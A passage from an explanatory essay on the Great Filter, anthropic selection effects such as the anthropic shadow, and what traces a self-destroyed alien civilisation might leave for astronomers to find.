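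Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their argument is stronger on the later steps than on the origin of life. They show that life could have begun many times on Earth without leaving evidence, but that doesn't establish how often life begins on other planets. The enormous uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' model therefore remains. Mills and colleagues also accept that planets with a different mass or chemistry might never build up much oxygen, so Earth may have been unusual from the start.

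If they are right, an important explanation for the silent sky gets weaker, and a danger ahead of us becomes somewhat more likely. But the sky may seem silent mainly because astronomers have hardly searched it. In 2018 Jason Wright, one of Mills's co-authors, and two colleagues compared the radio searches so far to examining a hot tub's worth of water from all of Earth's oceans. The lack of searching matters less for civilisations that spread across galaxies, which should be much easier to notice.

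Telescopes could eventually test whether there are hard steps. If there are none, many of the older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air, and signs of technology should be common on planets old enough. If the origin of life is a hard step, most such planets should show no sign of life.

Mars could provide evidence sooner. Bostrom hopes that probes will find it lifeless, because life that began there independently would mean that the improbable step probably comes after the origin of life. Suppose the Great Filter has a one-in-six chance of being at each of the five candidate past steps, and the same chance of being ahead of us. Finding independent microbes on Mars would rule out the origin of life as the filter and raise the chance that the filter is ahead from 17 to 20 per cent. Finding fossil animals would rule out four of the five past steps and raise that chance to 50 per cent.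 But Martian meteorites have reached Earth, and rock from Earth may have reached Mars, so scientists would first have to show that the Martian life wasn't related to ours.

### What one example can establish

The human example shows that natural selection can produce a species that builds nuclear weapons, and that such a species can survive for at least 81 years with them. We can't be sure that humans have reached the threshold in its strictest sense, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

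A single example is a very poor guide to how often something happens. Let p be the share of technological species that meet the threshold, and suppose you start by thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If you pick one species at random and find that it has met the threshold, your best estimate of p rises from a half to two-thirds. The chance that p is above 99 per cent rises only from 1 to 2 per cent, which gives very little support to a universal claim.

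Humans aren't a random pick either. Bostrom points out that all observers come from planets where intelligent life arose, however rare such planets are. A similar selection effect may apply to the threshold, since astronomers started to ask whether civilisations destroy themselves only after humans had built the bomb. If only endangered species ask this question, everyone who asks it will find their own species in danger, whatever the value of p, and the best estimate of p should stay at a half. A safe species might also ask out of curiosity, so the human case is probably some evidence, but weaker evidence than a random pick would be. The separate histories of the Old World and the Americas don't solve this problem, because both are human histories.

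### The anthropic shadow

Survival is also hard to interpret because only survivors are there to observe the evidence, a bias called an observation selection effect. In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described one such effect, which they called the anthropic shadow. A species cannot find in its recent past any disaster that would have prevented it from existing.

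Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a great catastrophe. It strikes 500 of them, and life capable of producing observers survives on only 50 of those. Observers therefore appear on 550 planets, and on only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, do they find the catastrophe in their past. If they took their records at face value, they would badly underestimate the danger. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and leaves observers with probability Q, the share of observers who find it in their records is

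PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković had already developed a toy model of this kind in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the error. This parameter is the real risk divided by the apparent risk, and it is 5.5 in the example with 1,000 planets.

For some natural disasters, researchers can avoid the problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic events that could destroy a whole planet. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before such an event had much time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, so the events must be rare. This method works only for dangers that don't depend on what a planet's inhabitants do, so it can't be applied to the ones that matter for the dual-use threshold.

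In a 2024 working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow makes our records misleading. He accepts that we could never discover that a past catastrophe had wiped out all life on Earth, but argues that this doesn't create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias.

The disagreement is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose you don't know whether your planet is dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, or safe, with a 5 per cent chance. On either kind of planet, a catastrophe would leave observers only one time in ten, and you find no record of a catastrophe on yours. If you take your existence for granted, this tells you very little, since 91 per cent of observers on dangerous planets and 99 per cent of those on safe ones have clean records. But if your existence counts as evidence, the clean record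 favours the safe planet by nearly two to one, because a safe planet ends up with both observers and a clean record 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one only 50 per cent.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports counting our survival as evidence. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though you could never have observed the opposite result.

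The case for counting survival as evidence is even stronger for the years since 1945. Nobody was around before the first humans to predict whether they would appear, but many people alive today were alive in 1945 and could have predicted then how likely civilisation was to last until now. They can now check that prediction, so their survival is evidence in the ordinary way, even though they couldn't have checked it if they had died.

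Our survival is only weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, just as 81 years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. Someone who initially thought the yearly risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent should, after 81 years, be about 68 per cent confident in the lower figure. If the anthropic shadow cancelled this evidence completely, their confidence would stay at 50 per cent. Ćirković, who helped to name the shadow, wrote in 2009 that human survival gives us "at least a vague Bayesian argument" against the idea that civilisations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power.

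The shadow matters much less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave somebody to record them. Suppose the annual risk of war since 1945 had been 1.4 per cent, which gives a 68 per cent chance of at least one war by now. If nine such wars in ten left survivors to record them, about 66 per cent of histories with survivors would include a war. The shadow would therefore make war look only slightly less likely than it was, and it wouldn't hide near misses at all.

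Even if humans have been fairly safe since 1945, other species may not be, and 81 years is too short to rule out an early end. In the main example from Sotos's model of biological attacks, almost no civilisation lasts 10,000 years, yet 92 per cent survive their first 81 years.

### Looking for dead civilisations

Astronomers could learn more by finding a civilisation that had destroyed itself. Stevens and colleagues considered what traces each form of self-destruction would leave and how long those traces would be detectable.

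| Cause | Possible trace | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Glowing air, damaged ozone and dust | Up to 5 years | An asteroid impact also raises dust |
| Engineered disease | Methane and ethane from decay | 1 to 30 years | Very brief unless other animals die too |
| Runaway self-copying machines | Dusty air and artificial deserts | Over 1,000 years | Much of it looks like natural dust |
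| Nuclear waste dumped into a star | Unusual elements in the starlight | Over 100,000 years | The civilisation may still be alive |
| Air pollution | Industrial gases such as CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | The civilisation may still be alive |
| Debris in orbit | A faint ring around the planet | Up to 100,000 years | Too faint for the telescopes of 2015 |
| Destruction of the planet | A disc of debris around the star | Up to 100,000 years | It looks like a natural collision |

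These times are rough estimates. Stevens and colleagues also give shorter times for some traces, such as a few thousand years for the ring of debris.

A nuclear war would be very hard to see from another star. If all of Earth's warheads exploded at once, the flash would look as bright as a fairly near natural gamma-ray burst to an observer about eight times as far from Earth as the Sun is, still inside the Solar System. To be visible from another star, a war would have to release at least a billion times more energy. The glow in the atmosphere would last longer than the flash, but astronomers would probably need to see several effects in quick succession to rule out a natural cause.

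Air pollution is more promising. Some CFCs break down within decades, while related gases last for many thousands of years. If astronomers found only the long-lasting kinds, the factories must have stopped. But the inhabitants might have banned the gases, as humans did with CFCs, so the evidence could also come from a civilisation that had governed a dangerous technology successfully.

One study estimated that the James Webb Space Telescope could in theory detect CFCs at ten times Earth's level on a planet passing in front of a white dwarf, a small dead star that makes the planet's air easier to study. For ordinary stars, Stevens and colleagues expected Webb to do best with planets orbiting small red stars within about 33 light years. They expected later telescopes to study many more planets.

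We can infer little from not having found such traces yet, as a rough calculation shows. The number visible at any time is the rate at which civilisations die multiplied by how long their traces last. Suppose one civilisation in the Galaxy destroyed itself every century, which is probably a very optimistic rate. If nuclear war left a trace for five years, the chance of one being visible anywhere in the Galaxy at a given moment would be only 5 per cent. Pollution that lasted 100,000 years would be visible in about 1,000 cases among 100 billion stars. But only a few hundred stars lie within 33 light years, so the chance that one of them had a polluted dead planet would be about three in a million.

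Traces can disappear on Earth too. Mills and colleagues mention that an industrial civilisation might have existed here in the past 540 million years and left nothing that geologists could distinguish from natural changes. There is no evidence that one did, but it would be hard to rule out.

If astronomers found a dead civilisation and could show that it had destroyed itself, they would know of a second species that had reached the threshold. They still couldn't estimate how many species die this way from a count of living and dead civilisations, because survivors would be heavily over-represented in any survey. A war that left a trace for five years would be 20,000 times harder to detect than a living civilisation whose pollution lasted 100,000 years.
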